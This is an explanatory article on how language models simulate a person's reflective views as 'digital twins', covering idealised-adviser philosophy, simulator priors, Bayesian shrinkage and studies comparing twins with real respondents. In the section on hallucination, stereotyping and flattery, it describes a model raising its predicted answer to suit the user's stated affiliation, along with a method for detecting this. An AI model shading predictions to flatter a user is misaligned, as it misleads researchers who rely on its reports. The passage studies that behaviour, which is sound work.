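# How a language model's own tendencies fill the gaps when it predicts what a person would conclude on reflection

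## What it means to ask a model for a person's reflective view

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In much of that text, people talk about themselves and their opinions, so a model can also produce answers that a particular person might give. Researchers now give a model interviews, survey answers or writings from a real person and tell it to answer new questions as that person. A model set up this way is called a digital twin, and everything it receives about the person is called the record.

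Most studies of digital twins concern opinions that the person already holds, because researchers can ask the person the same question and compare the answers. Opinions that the person has not yet formed are harder to study. These include the person's reflective view, which is what they would conclude after learning more, considering more arguments or thinking longer. An example is what someone would think of a policy after reading the evidence on it, or after hearing good arguments against their present position. No record contains this view, but a model will still answer when asked for it. Part of its answer comes from its simulator prior, which is the answer or spread of answers it leans towards when the record does not settle the question.

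Philosophers were interested in reflective views long before language models existed. According to several theories of value, a person's reflective views determine what is good for that person.

### The idealised adviser

People often want things that turn out badly for them, and often admit afterwards that they would have chosen differently had they known more. Idealised adviser theories start from this fact and hold that what is good for someone is what a better-informed, clearer-thinking version of that person would want for them.

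The philosopher Peter Railton sets out the idea in a 1986 essay, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003). He imagines a person, A, and an idealised counterpart, A+, who has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination and knows everything about A's body, mind, history and surroundings. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition, rather than what A+ wants for himself. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, who knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, would want him to want clear fluids.

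Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, his digestion, the drinks within reach and his ability to acquire new tastes, not because of the adviser's verdict. Railton calls such a set of facts the reduction basis. If a machine took the adviser's role, its answer could likewise be right only because of facts about the person. Railton also expects similar people in similar circumstances to have similar interests. This is probably the best reason to think that a model trained on other people's words could get anything right about someone it has only a partial record of.

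Michael Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, distinguishes two ways of using an idealised self. On the example model, a person has reason to do what their idealised self would want to do in its own ideal circumstances. On the advice model, a person has reason to do what their idealised self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. For example, a recovering gambler's perfectly rational counterpart could walk through a casino unharmed, but would advise the gambler to take another street. Smith finds the example model implausible and defends the advice model, which is also the form of Railton's account.

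Smith describes idealised desires as maximally coherent, meaning that they meet all the principles of reason governing desires. He builds on Bernard Williams's account of reasons, which allows that two people could want different things even after full idealisation. Unlike Williams, Smith argues that idealised desires can justify an action only if everyone's would converge, because they would otherwise be too arbitrary. He leaves open whether they would converge.

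This disagreement affects how much a simulation should rely on a person's record. If idealised desires did converge, the record would matter less the longer the imagined reflection went on, and eventually everyone in the same circumstances would reach the same answer. If Williams is right, the starting point can keep making a difference however long the reflection lasts, and a simulation that loses track of it no longer simulates that person. On either view, a few months or a year of thought falls far short of full idealisation, so the record should matter a good deal over such a period.

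### A version meant for machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the same kind of idea to artificial intelligence. He asked what to tell a machine to do if it were far more capable than any human. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, and he calls the choice of box A Fred's decision. He uses the word "dynamic" for a procedure that takes in knowledge about Fred and outputs his volition.

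The full proposal covers all of humanity. The machine would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", in Yudkowsky's words, and were improved in some other ways. It would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, describes it as far too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

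Critics object to different parts of the idea of extrapolating what people would want on reflection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. They think societies work because they have ways of handling conflict between people who continue to disagree. Their objection is to expecting agreement between people, so it mostly doesn't apply to extrapolating a single person's views. *Positive Alignment* (2026) goes a little further and declines to assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to any coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make the more practical objection that the standard of correctness is still what people would want, so using it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation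 first. That difficulty is just as great for one person's reflective view as for humanity's.

Yudkowsky himself saw several ways in which an extrapolation could go wrong, and named three quantities to describe them:

- Spread is unpredictability in the result, as when the best available forecast is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not.
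- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

He thought that people should extrapolate their friends' wishes only over short distances, because human guesses are unreliable and the temptation to run other people's lives is strong. He also thought that an early machine faced with too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He warned that someone could apply the term "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that doesn't extrapolate volition at all, such as one that models Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

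### How a language model could take the adviser's place

Yudkowsky didn't specify how the dynamic works, calling it "something complicated". A language model is one candidate for the role. The model receives a record $r$, a description $k$ of what the person has learned or done in the imagined case, and a question $q$ with an instruction to answer as the person. It computes a probability distribution over possible answers, $p(y \mid r, k, q)$, and the user draws one or more answers from it. The model computes this distribution the same way whether or not the events in $k$ happened.

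An online essay, *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants*, recommends something very close to this, which is training models to predict what a user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. The essay acknowledges that the correct prediction becomes less clear as the imagined resources grow. A user could really write a short story in a few hours, so there is a fact for the prediction to match. But spending a year perfecting one email to a manager is such an odd scenario that it is unclear what the model should predict.

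One of the two main kinds of language model is the base model, which has been through only the first stage of training. In this stage, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles, code and forum conversations. A base model only continues text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares it to an author, because predicting a speech or an argument on a forum requires some model of the speaker's beliefs and aims. Researchers can't simply tell a base model to be a certain person, so they write the start of a document in which that person speaks next. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) formatted their questions as a dialogue between an interviewer and a participant, stated the participant's demographic group in an earlier turn, and let the base model write the reply.

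Developers then usually train the model further on dialogues between a user and an assistant, and reinforce replies that are helpful and accurate. This is called post-training, and commercial chatbots use post-trained models. Marks and colleagues regard post-training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate. If they are right, a post-trained model told to answer as a retired teacher may be producing the Assistant's impression of a retired teacher. But post-trained models do follow instructions, so Grief-Albert and colleagues could tell theirs to simulate a participant. It is difficult to compare base and post-trained versions of the strongest models because developers do not release the base versions.

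Prompting a model means giving it text to respond to, which changes the probabilities of different continuations but not the model itself. In the largest interview-based study of this kind, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 adults in the United States for about two hours each. They put a person's transcript (about 6,500 words on average), survey answers or both in the prompt and instructed the model to imitate that person. The prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) begins "You are an AI assistant simulating this participant" and then instructs the model to predict the rating of a new message by comparing it with up to seven that the participant has already rated. This is sensible advice if the participant has rated a similar message, but not much help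 otherwise.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on a chosen set of examples. Post-training is a large-scale case of this. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on transcripts annotated with the timing of speech, to reproduce an individual's conversational style. Park and colleagues instead trained an open model on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions, then tested it on other participants. This method requires people who have already answered the question. To use it for reflective views, researchers would need a group of people who had actually done the reading and thinking that is only imagined for everyone else.

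### Ana and what her record lacks

Ana, an invented example used from here on, is a retired nurse whose record consists of a two-hour interview and a few hundred survey answers. Real records of this size include the transcripts from Park and colleagues and the dataset in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), for which 2,058 people each spent an average of 2.42 hours answering about 500 questions. In her interview, Ana talks about her wards, her family and her pension, and at some length about stroke patients who could no longer speak. Nobody asked her about insects. A researcher asks a model how strongly, from 0 to 100, Ana would support public spending on insect welfare after a year of reading about insect minds.

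This question is more modest than Railton's. His adviser knows everything and says what is good for A. Ana would know a fair amount about one subject, and her question is about a public policy that might cost her money and bring her nothing. Smith's distinction still applies. After a year of study, Ana might be fond of beetles and want money spent on them, yet not want her earlier self to vote based on a fondness she didn't yet have. The example uses the simpler reading, which is the number Ana herself would give at the end of the year.

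Even for everyday questions, a record leaves a lot open. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every twin as a lossy representation because no set of inputs fully captures a person. Park and colleagues tested their simulations on the General Social Survey, a standard American opinion survey, and found that the interviews explicitly contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions. For about four in ten, the answer could be inferred from the interviews using general knowledge. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. About half of the questions had neither kind of support, and all of them concerned people as they already were.

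Ana's question depends on a year that never took place, so her record doesn't contain the facts she would learn, the arguments she would notice, or the weight she would give them.

Even the facts, which look easiest to supply, depend on which books Ana would choose in her year of reading about insect minds. A researcher can write facts into the prompt, or rely on whatever the model's training text contained about insect nervous systems, injuries and farming, but the question doesn't specify which books she reads. She might start with a popular book about bees and read five more like it, or she might get interested in what welfare rules would cost farmers. Fred's case needed only one fact, the location of the diamond, and everyone could agree on it.

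Ana also would not take in every argument she came across. She might skim past the claim that insects are so numerous that even a small chance of suffering matters, and then spend a week on a page about animals that cannot report pain. The Arbital article treats considering more arguments and gaining true beliefs as separate directions of extrapolation, and Ana could easily finish the year well informed about insects without ever having thought about the strongest case for or against spending money on them. If the prompt lists no arguments, the model has to supply some, and the ones most common in its training text may not be the ones that would have made Ana stop and think.

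Even if the researcher fixed the reading list and wrote out every argument in full, Ana's answer could still be 20 or 80, because she has yet to weigh the arguments. *Work Agents* (2026) makes this point about professionals. Two analysts with identical files may still disagree because they start from different assumptions and accept different trade-offs, so a twin has to learn how its person weighs evidence. Ana's stroke patients may have taught her to take a flinch seriously even when no words come with it. The same career taught her triage, which would mean spending scarce money first on patients whose need is beyond doubt. The transcript includes both lessons but no ranking of them, and whether any further fact about Ana would determine one is contested.

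An especially useful addition to Ana's record might be an occasion when she read up on an unfamiliar subject, with a note of what she thought before and after. *Work Agents* recommends testing a twin on held-out cases of this kind, in which the person made or assessed a decision from comparable information. Ordinary interviews and surveys seldom collect such cases. Without them the model still returns a number, whereas Yudkowsky wanted his machine to stop and call a programmer. A reader can't tell whether a 62 came from Ana's years on the wards or from what people in general write about insects.

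## What a simulator prior is and how it fills a gap

A researcher can delete Ana's record $r$ from the prompt and run the model again to see how it would answer the insect question knowing nothing about her. The model then computes the simulator prior, $p(y \mid k, q)$, a distribution over answers that depends only on the scenario $k$ (a year of reading about insect minds) and the question $q$. With the record included, the model computes the full distribution $p(y \mid r, k, q)$. If the two distributions are identical, her record did not affect the prediction.

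The shorter prompt may tell the model to answer as "a person" or "an American adult", or may not say whom to answer as, and these choices may give different results. A prior is therefore specific to one model and one wording. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) measured it by having models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire twice, once as the author of a real person's Facebook posts and once with no posts. Other researchers call a run with no personal information an empty persona.

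### Guessing who is speaking

The idea owes much to *Simulators* (2022), an online essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, which describes text prediction as "conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". The phrase refers to Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence. The rule multiplies each possibility's initial probability (the prior) by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one (the posterior). In janus's account, the possibilities are continuations of a text, their prior probabilities come from the training text, and the prompt is the evidence.

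Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the word that came next. When a prompt leaves the next word open, the model does best by spreading its probability over the candidates in proportion to how often each would follow. Most prompts leave a lot open. As janus points out, a couple of pages of text determine very little about the circumstances that produced them, and the model can fill in details as it needs them.

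Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this in an equation. They treat the text that people write as a mixture over possible speakers, which a well-trained base model approximates:

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

Here $u$ is the next thing someone says, $c$ is the text so far, and $z$ stands for the speaker's unstated beliefs, goals and emotions. The equation describes choosing a speaker who could have produced the text so far, then producing what that speaker would say next. Without a record, the speaker could be almost anyone who might answer a question about insects. Ana's interview makes most of these speakers improbable, but it leaves many who talk about wards and stroke patients as she does and disagree with each other about insects. The model fills the gap with a mixture of their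 answers.

This picture is idealised. *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, a critical reply, notes that only a perfect predictor would generate text with the same distribution as its training data, and that real models visibly depart from that distribution over long passages. These departures matter less when a model predicts Ana's single number than when it simulates a long deliberation. Kang and colleagues also apply the mixture account only to base models, because they think post-training gives a model a personality that depends little on context.

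### How the prior and the record combine

A simple model with normal distributions shows how much of an answer the prior supplies. Let the prior have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and suppose that the record, taken alone, points to an answer $x$ with a typical error of $e$. Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average:

$$\text{answer} = w\,x + (1-w)\,m, \qquad w = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

The weight $w$ on the record falls as the record becomes less informative about the question, which pulls the prediction towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this pull shrinkage.

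Suppose that for Ana the prior has mean 70 and standard deviation 10, while her record points to 30, perhaps because of what she said about triage. A near question might ask how strongly she would support moving money from hospital wards to animal shelters. Her interview covers ward funding at length, so the error might be only 5. The record then gets a weight of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8, and the answer is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38. The far question is about insects after a year of reading. If the prior and the 30 stay the same but the error is 20, the weight is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2 and the answer is 62, which is 24 points closer to the prior mean with no change in her record.

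A record that pointed to 60 with an error of 5 would also give 62, since 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62. That estimate would mostly reflect Ana, while the earlier one mostly reflects the prior. The posterior standard deviation is about 4.5 with the informative record and 8.9 with the uninformative one, but a researcher who asks for a single number doesn't see this difference.

Some evidence suggests that language models do something like this. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) asked nine models to estimate lengths, positions, distances and durations, and fitted the same formula to their answers. In one task, Llama-4 Maverick's estimates were closer to the middle of the range than the true values were, as people's estimates are. When the researchers made changes that should increase the weight on the prior, such as blurring the images,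 the more accurate models generally, but not always, shifted in the expected direction. These priors came from earlier trials in the same conversation, and the tasks didn't involve anyone's opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would give Ana's transcript the right weight.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of predicting a person. In one item, a speaker's favourite author might be Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers. The paper compares how far such evidence moved base models' probabilities with how far Bayes' rule required them to move, given the models' other probabilities. The probabilities usually moved in the right direction, but too little in every model. In the best model the paper tabulates, they moved slightly less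 than half as far as they should have, measured in log odds.

A model that treated Ana's record this way would give the prior more weight than the formula does. Halving the strength of the evidence has the same effect as doubling the squared error $e^2$, so the near answer would rise from 38 to about 43 and the far answer from 62 to about 66. But the models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models in the same family usually came closer to the correct update.

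### Where the prior comes from

A prior mean of 70 could have come from three places, and they don't deserve equal trust.

One is what people in general say. Models learn this from what people write, which doesn't represent everyone's views equally. People who write at length about insect minds are probably fonder of insects than most, so even a perfect predictor of text could overestimate public support for spending money on insects.

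Another is what people of Ana's type are thought to say. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that profiles containing little more than age, gender and occupation produced characters with distinctive personalities, which the paper compares to a detective inferring a suspect's traits from a few clues. For a retired nurse, the model might infer compassion and some impatience with abstract argument. Some of the text behind such inferences was written by nurses and some by people with opinions about nurses, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, suspect that digital twins may depend mostly on these demographic tendencies, even when the record of the person is much richer.

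The type slightly complicates the definition of the prior, because Ana's occupation is part of her record and deleting the record also deletes the type. If restoring the record moves the answer from 70 to 62, the word "nurse" alone could account for the whole change. A researcher can check this with a third prompt that contains only her age, sex and occupation.

The remaining source is the model's own default opinions. A post-trained model asked directly about insect welfare will often give a view, and this view may influence its predictions of what someone else would say. Di Cursi and colleagues separate such defaults from population tendencies, and their results show that the defaults can be less accurate. When Llama 3.1 filled in the whole questionnaire at once without seeing any posts, its agreeableness scores differed from the real users' scores by an average of 1.33 points on a five-point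 scale. Random draws from the scores of a large internet sample differed by an average of 0.75 points.

A researcher could find out which source dominates by comparing the prior with a real survey and with the answer the model gives when asked for its own opinion. If the public average were 45 and the model's own answer were 75, a prior of 70 would be much closer to the model's than to the public's.

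### Hallucination, stereotyping and flattery

A simulated Ana might mention in one run that her sister keeps bees, and in another that she has been afraid of wasps since childhood. Kang and colleagues say that such inconsistencies are "not a model error", because a short description fits many different people and each run produces one of them. They suggest adding each new trait to the prompt before the next question, or starting with a long life story that leaves less open. That seems right as long as everyone treats the sister as an invention. If a report on Ana lists the sister among the things she told the interviewer, that detail becomes a hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement presented as fact. Similarly, the 62 is a reasonable forecast under the assumptions above but would be a false report of what Ana thinks.

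Stereotyping is a misuse of the second source. A prior for retired nurses can have the wrong mean, or it can be too narrow, so that the model treats nurses as more alike than they are. A prior that is too narrow causes errors even when its mean is correct. If the prior's standard deviation in Ana's example were 5 instead of 10, the weight on her record for the near question would drop from 0.8 to 0.5, and her predicted answer would rise from 38 to 50.

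Whether group tendencies are accurate is a separate question from whether it is fair to use them. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment on judgements about people with GPT-4o and Claude. Both models' final probabilities were fairly close to what Bayes' rule gave from their own starting probabilities. This is weak evidence of careful updating, because most of the final probabilities were 95% or higher, which made good updating hard to tell from bad. Yet Claude gave the lowest possible fairness score every time it rated a person who had judged in this Bayesian way. This suggests that a model may use a group tendency in its own answers and still call it unfair when asked.

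Flattery depends on the person using the model. If the researcher mentions working for an insect charity and the predicted answer for Ana rises from 62 to 75, neither her record nor the prior explains the change. Flattery is harder to identify when the user's remark could be real evidence, for example if the user is Ana's daughter. To separate flattery from a reasonable response to what the user said, *BASIL* (2025) asks a model for its probabilities before and after new information, and compares the second answer with what Bayes' rule implies given the first.

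### Why shrinking can be the right thing to do

It is tempting to regard any contribution from the prior as contamination. Statisticians, however, shrink estimates on purpose, because doing so lowers the average error. Imagine many people whose true answers follow the prior in Ana's example, each with a record as informative as hers. These are the average squared errors of three ways of estimating their answers:

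| Method | Near question | Far question |
|---|---|---|
| Record alone | 25 | 400 |
| Prior alone | 100 | 100 |
| Both, weighted by the formula | 20 | 80 |

On the far question, predicting from the record alone is four times worse than ignoring the record. A simulation that used no prior would stay closer to the record but be less accurate about most of the people.

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for unusual people. If Ana's true answer to the far question is 30, shrinkage gives an estimate of about 62, while estimates from her record alone would scatter widely but centre on 30. Shrinkage helps on the far question when a person's true answer is within about 24 points of 70, which would exclude Ana but include nearly 99% of people if the prior is correct.

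The personality results of Di Cursi and colleagues show the same pattern. When GPT-4 read users' posts and answered one item at a time, its average error on openness was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for random draws. The error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness, but about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. So a method that looked good on average would have produced a poor twin of someone with little interest in new ideas.

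All of this assumes the prior is right. If it is 20 points too high, it adds 4 points to every near answer and 16 to every far one. Ma and colleagues saw a version of this when they gave models a deliberately biased range of earlier values, and the models' errors grew. Collecting more twins doesn't help, because a mistaken prior pushes all of them in the same direction, so the error doesn't cancel out in an average the way mistakes in individual records tend to.

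Even a correct prior makes simulated people too similar if a researcher takes the best estimate for each person. In the far example, the true answers have a standard deviation of 10, but the best estimates have a standard deviation of only about 4.5. Drawing a random answer from each person's posterior restores the full spread, but doubles the average squared error for individuals from 80 to 160. The best estimate is therefore better for predicting Ana's answer, while random draws are better for describing how answers vary across the population.

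Labelling each estimate with its prior and weight would prevent much of this confusion. A reader who sees 62 next to a prior of 70 and a weight of 0.2 knows not to treat the 62 as something learned about Ana.

### If language models are not Bayesian

The account so far describes language models in Bayesian terms, and several researchers doubt that this description fits. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether language models meet a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information. If the learner fills in some unseen data points from its own predictions, its later predictions should stay the same on average, because it has learned nothing new. Falck and colleagues found that the models they tested violated this condition, and concluded that learning from examples in a prompt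 is not Bayesian.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) applies the objection to simulated people. Madden argues that a model asked to answer as a Midwestern farmer imitates what such a person might say, without sampling from a population of farmers or updating a belief about that population. She warns that the prediction for the hundredth simulated participant could depend on the order in which the model generated the earlier ones. She recommends treating models as powerful pattern matchers and checking their output against human data.

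Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, think order effects prove less than this. They treat a departure from Bayes' rule as a measurable shortfall rather than a refutation of the Bayesian account. In their tests, models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian answer than to one that fits the observed data and ignores the prior. The difference was largest when data was scarce, which is also when a prior matters most.

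*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) has the task most like reading a record. A model is shown a user's choices among three flights over several rounds and has to recommend a flight in the next round. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B matched an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations about as often as chance would. It matched them 84% of the time after fine-tuning on the ideal assistant's recommendations, and 69% after fine-tuning on the users' true choices. A small model can evidently learn to infer one person's preferences from their behaviour, but this one did not do so by default.

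More recent models do better when they can work through a problem before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models an explicit prior over eight invented protein classes and the exact probabilities linking each class to experimental results. The models' answers were far from the correct posterior without reasoning and very close to it with reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled cases that have no exact formula when it could run code. But nobody can give a model the probability that a woman who talks about triage in a certain way will come to care about beetles. The model has to estimate that probability itself, and if the estimate is bad, doing the arithmetic perfectly won't correct it.

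Filbry and colleagues also found that when they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were inconsistent in almost every test. Within one conversation, the inconsistencies nearly vanished for the two newer models. A researcher who wants the model's prior for Ana has to ask in a separate conversation that leaves out her record, so Bayes' rule may not connect the answer with the record to the answer without it.

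The definition of the simulator prior still holds, because it refers only to two distributions that a researcher can sample by running two prompts. Similarly, *BASIL* treats a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it outputs and assumes nothing about its internal states. If the model's average answer for Ana is 70 without the record and 62 with it, the record moved the answer by 8 points, whatever process inside the model caused the change. The shrinkage formula becomes a standard of comparison rather than a description of the mechanism. Without the Bayesian assumption, a researcher can't presume that a model gives the record the weight it deserves, or even that it relies more on the prior when a question is further from the record. A researcher can establish either only by comparing the model's answers with real people's.

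## How well simulations match real individuals

A model that misjudges what Ana thinks today is unlikely to do better at predicting what she would think after a year of reading. Two large experiments have compared simulations with people's present answers, and their results seem to conflict. Park and colleagues found that a rich record of a person made simulations much more accurate. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that giving a model more than 500 answers from each person hardly improved accuracy.

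### A two-hour interview and a retest

A voice program conducted Park and colleagues' 1,052 interviews in the summer of 2024. It followed a script from the American Voices Project that covers people's life stories, work, health, money and politics. It also added about 80 follow-up questions per interview. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. They gave the same answer as before to 79.5% of the survey questions, which is the benchmark for the simulations.

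The first version of the paper came out in 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the paper's headline result was that simulations replicated people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people replicated their own. Even weak methods score high on this ratio. A method that always picks the most common answer in the sample, using no information about the individual, is right 59.3% of the time. People replicated their own answers with 79.5% accuracy, so this method scores about 75%, and the simulations' 85% has to be compared with that.

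For the 2026 revision, Park and colleagues dropped 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as interview questions, and reran everything with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic. The last column below scores each method on a scale where the most common answer is 0% and the retest is 100%.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
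| Simulation from a short self-description | 59.7% | 2% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The model did barely better than guessing the most common answer when it was given a person's age, sex, race, party and ideology. An interview closed half the gap, and an interview plus survey answers closed two thirds. The retest is also a demanding standard, because answers were more stable over the two weeks than earlier estimates of the survey's reliability would suggest. Park and colleagues think some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

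The combined simulations also did as well as a conventional statistical model (72.6%) trained on about 840 other participants' answers to each target question, even though the simulations were given no one's answers to that question. This is the paper's most impressive result, and it matters for reflective views because there are usually no such answers to train on. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model did better still, at 75.2%. The same training with only demographics in the record reached 62.2%, so most of the benefit depended on having the fuller records.

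Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points, almost equally for simulations with the full record and for those with only demographics. With demographics alone, GPT-4o had scored 56.2%, which is worse than always choosing the most common answer. The newer model seems to have gained mostly from better predicting what people in general say, rather than from using each person's record better.

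Much of the interview was unnecessary. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it.

The simulations' accuracy depended more on what the interviews covered than on how long they were. Transcripts contained or implied the answers to about 70% of the questions on facts and behaviour, but only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. Interview simulations were also more accurate on facts and behaviour, scoring 0.46 compared with about 0.28 on attitudes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People retaking the survey scored around 0.6 on both. Adding survey answers raised the simulations'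 attitude score to about 0.4, presumably because people's attitudes on one subject predict their attitudes on another well. Ana's insect question is about an attitude, so the attitude scores are the relevant ones for her.

Simulations based on interviews were about five points more accurate than those based on demographics, even when the interview transcript neither stated nor implied the answer. Park and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this.

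Richer records did not improve predictions in the economic games. In one game, each of four players receives $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the researchers double and divide equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations from demographics missed people's choices by 0.27 on average, and simulations from the full record missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. In the transcripts, people talked for two hours about their lives and values, but none said how they would play, and the model found any basis for inferring it in only about one case in twenty.

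Three of the paper's authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues made simulated twins of people in the Twin-2K-500 records by putting each person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. More than half of the answers come from personality tests. The rest cover demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices people would pay, and classic experiments on errors of judgement. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, on topics including privacy, luxury goods, hiring by algorithm and the sharing of misinformation. Before collecting any data, they registered 164 outcomes to compare.

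Many of the studies were unpublished or newly designed, so the model could not have learned their results in training. It may have seen results from the General Social Survey, which has been running for decades.

Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale's range. A twin that answers 5 when the person answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Peng and colleagues also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

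| What the model received | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is about what always choosing the midpoint of a scale would score (0.75) if people's answers were spread evenly along it. The full record of more than 500 answers improved on the empty persona by only 0.014. The same panel had earlier scored 0.817 when retested on other tasks. If that figure applied here, the full record would have closed about a sixth of the gap between using an empty persona and asking the person again.

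The correlations improved more, but from a low base. Even the empty persona's correlation was slightly above zero, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model responded to the wording.

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain how a full record can improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is one point off, but only the twins built from full records put the two people in the right order. In the real data for this question, the correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

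The records seem to contain little about these questions, which may explain the low average correlation. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same records and up to 650 participants' real answers for each outcome. The correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. The twins did as well as this model when it was trained on about 180 participants' answers. Newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the results overall. The highest correlation for a language model, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its answers set to zero.

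The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 under its funhouse-mirrors title. The journal's news release, reprinted by Scimex as *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the number of participants as 1,784 and reports the same pattern. The twins were only slightly more accurate than a generic persona. Their answers correlated modestly with people's, though more strongly than demographic personas' answers did.

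### Two ways to compute a correlation

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between people's personality scores and those of the combined simulations. They correlate across the scores of one person at a time, so their figure can't be compared directly with the 0.197 from Peng and colleagues, who correlate across people on one question at a time.

In the invented example below, three people rate their support for three kinds of public spending from 0 to 10. Each cell shows the person's answer, then the simulation's.

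| | Hospitals | Space research | Statues | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 9 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 0.996 |
| Carla | 8 / 9 | 5 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 1.000 |
| Dev | 7 / 7 | 6 / 5 | 3 / 1 | 0.996 |
| **Correlation across people** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | |

The simulation seems nearly perfect when we compare each person's answers across different items (the rows), because everyone prefers hospitals to statues and the model predicts this. When we compare different people's answers on the same item (the columns), the average correlation between simulated and real answers is 0.17. For example, the simulation's lowest answer on statues is for Dev, who likes them most.

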